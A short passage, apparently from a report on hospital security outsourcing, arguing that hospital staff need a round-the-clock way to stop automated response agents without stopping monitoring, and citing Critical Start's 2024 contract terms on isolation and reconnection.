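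Finally, the hospital's own staff should be able at any hour to stop the agents from acting without stopping the monitoring. If a faulty agent suspends one account a minute and the hospital takes 20 minutes to reach someone at the provider who can stop it, another 20 employees lose access. Critical Start's 2024 terms let a client opt out of having its computers isolated, but a client that asks the company to reconnect an isolated computer gives up any claim over the reconnection.
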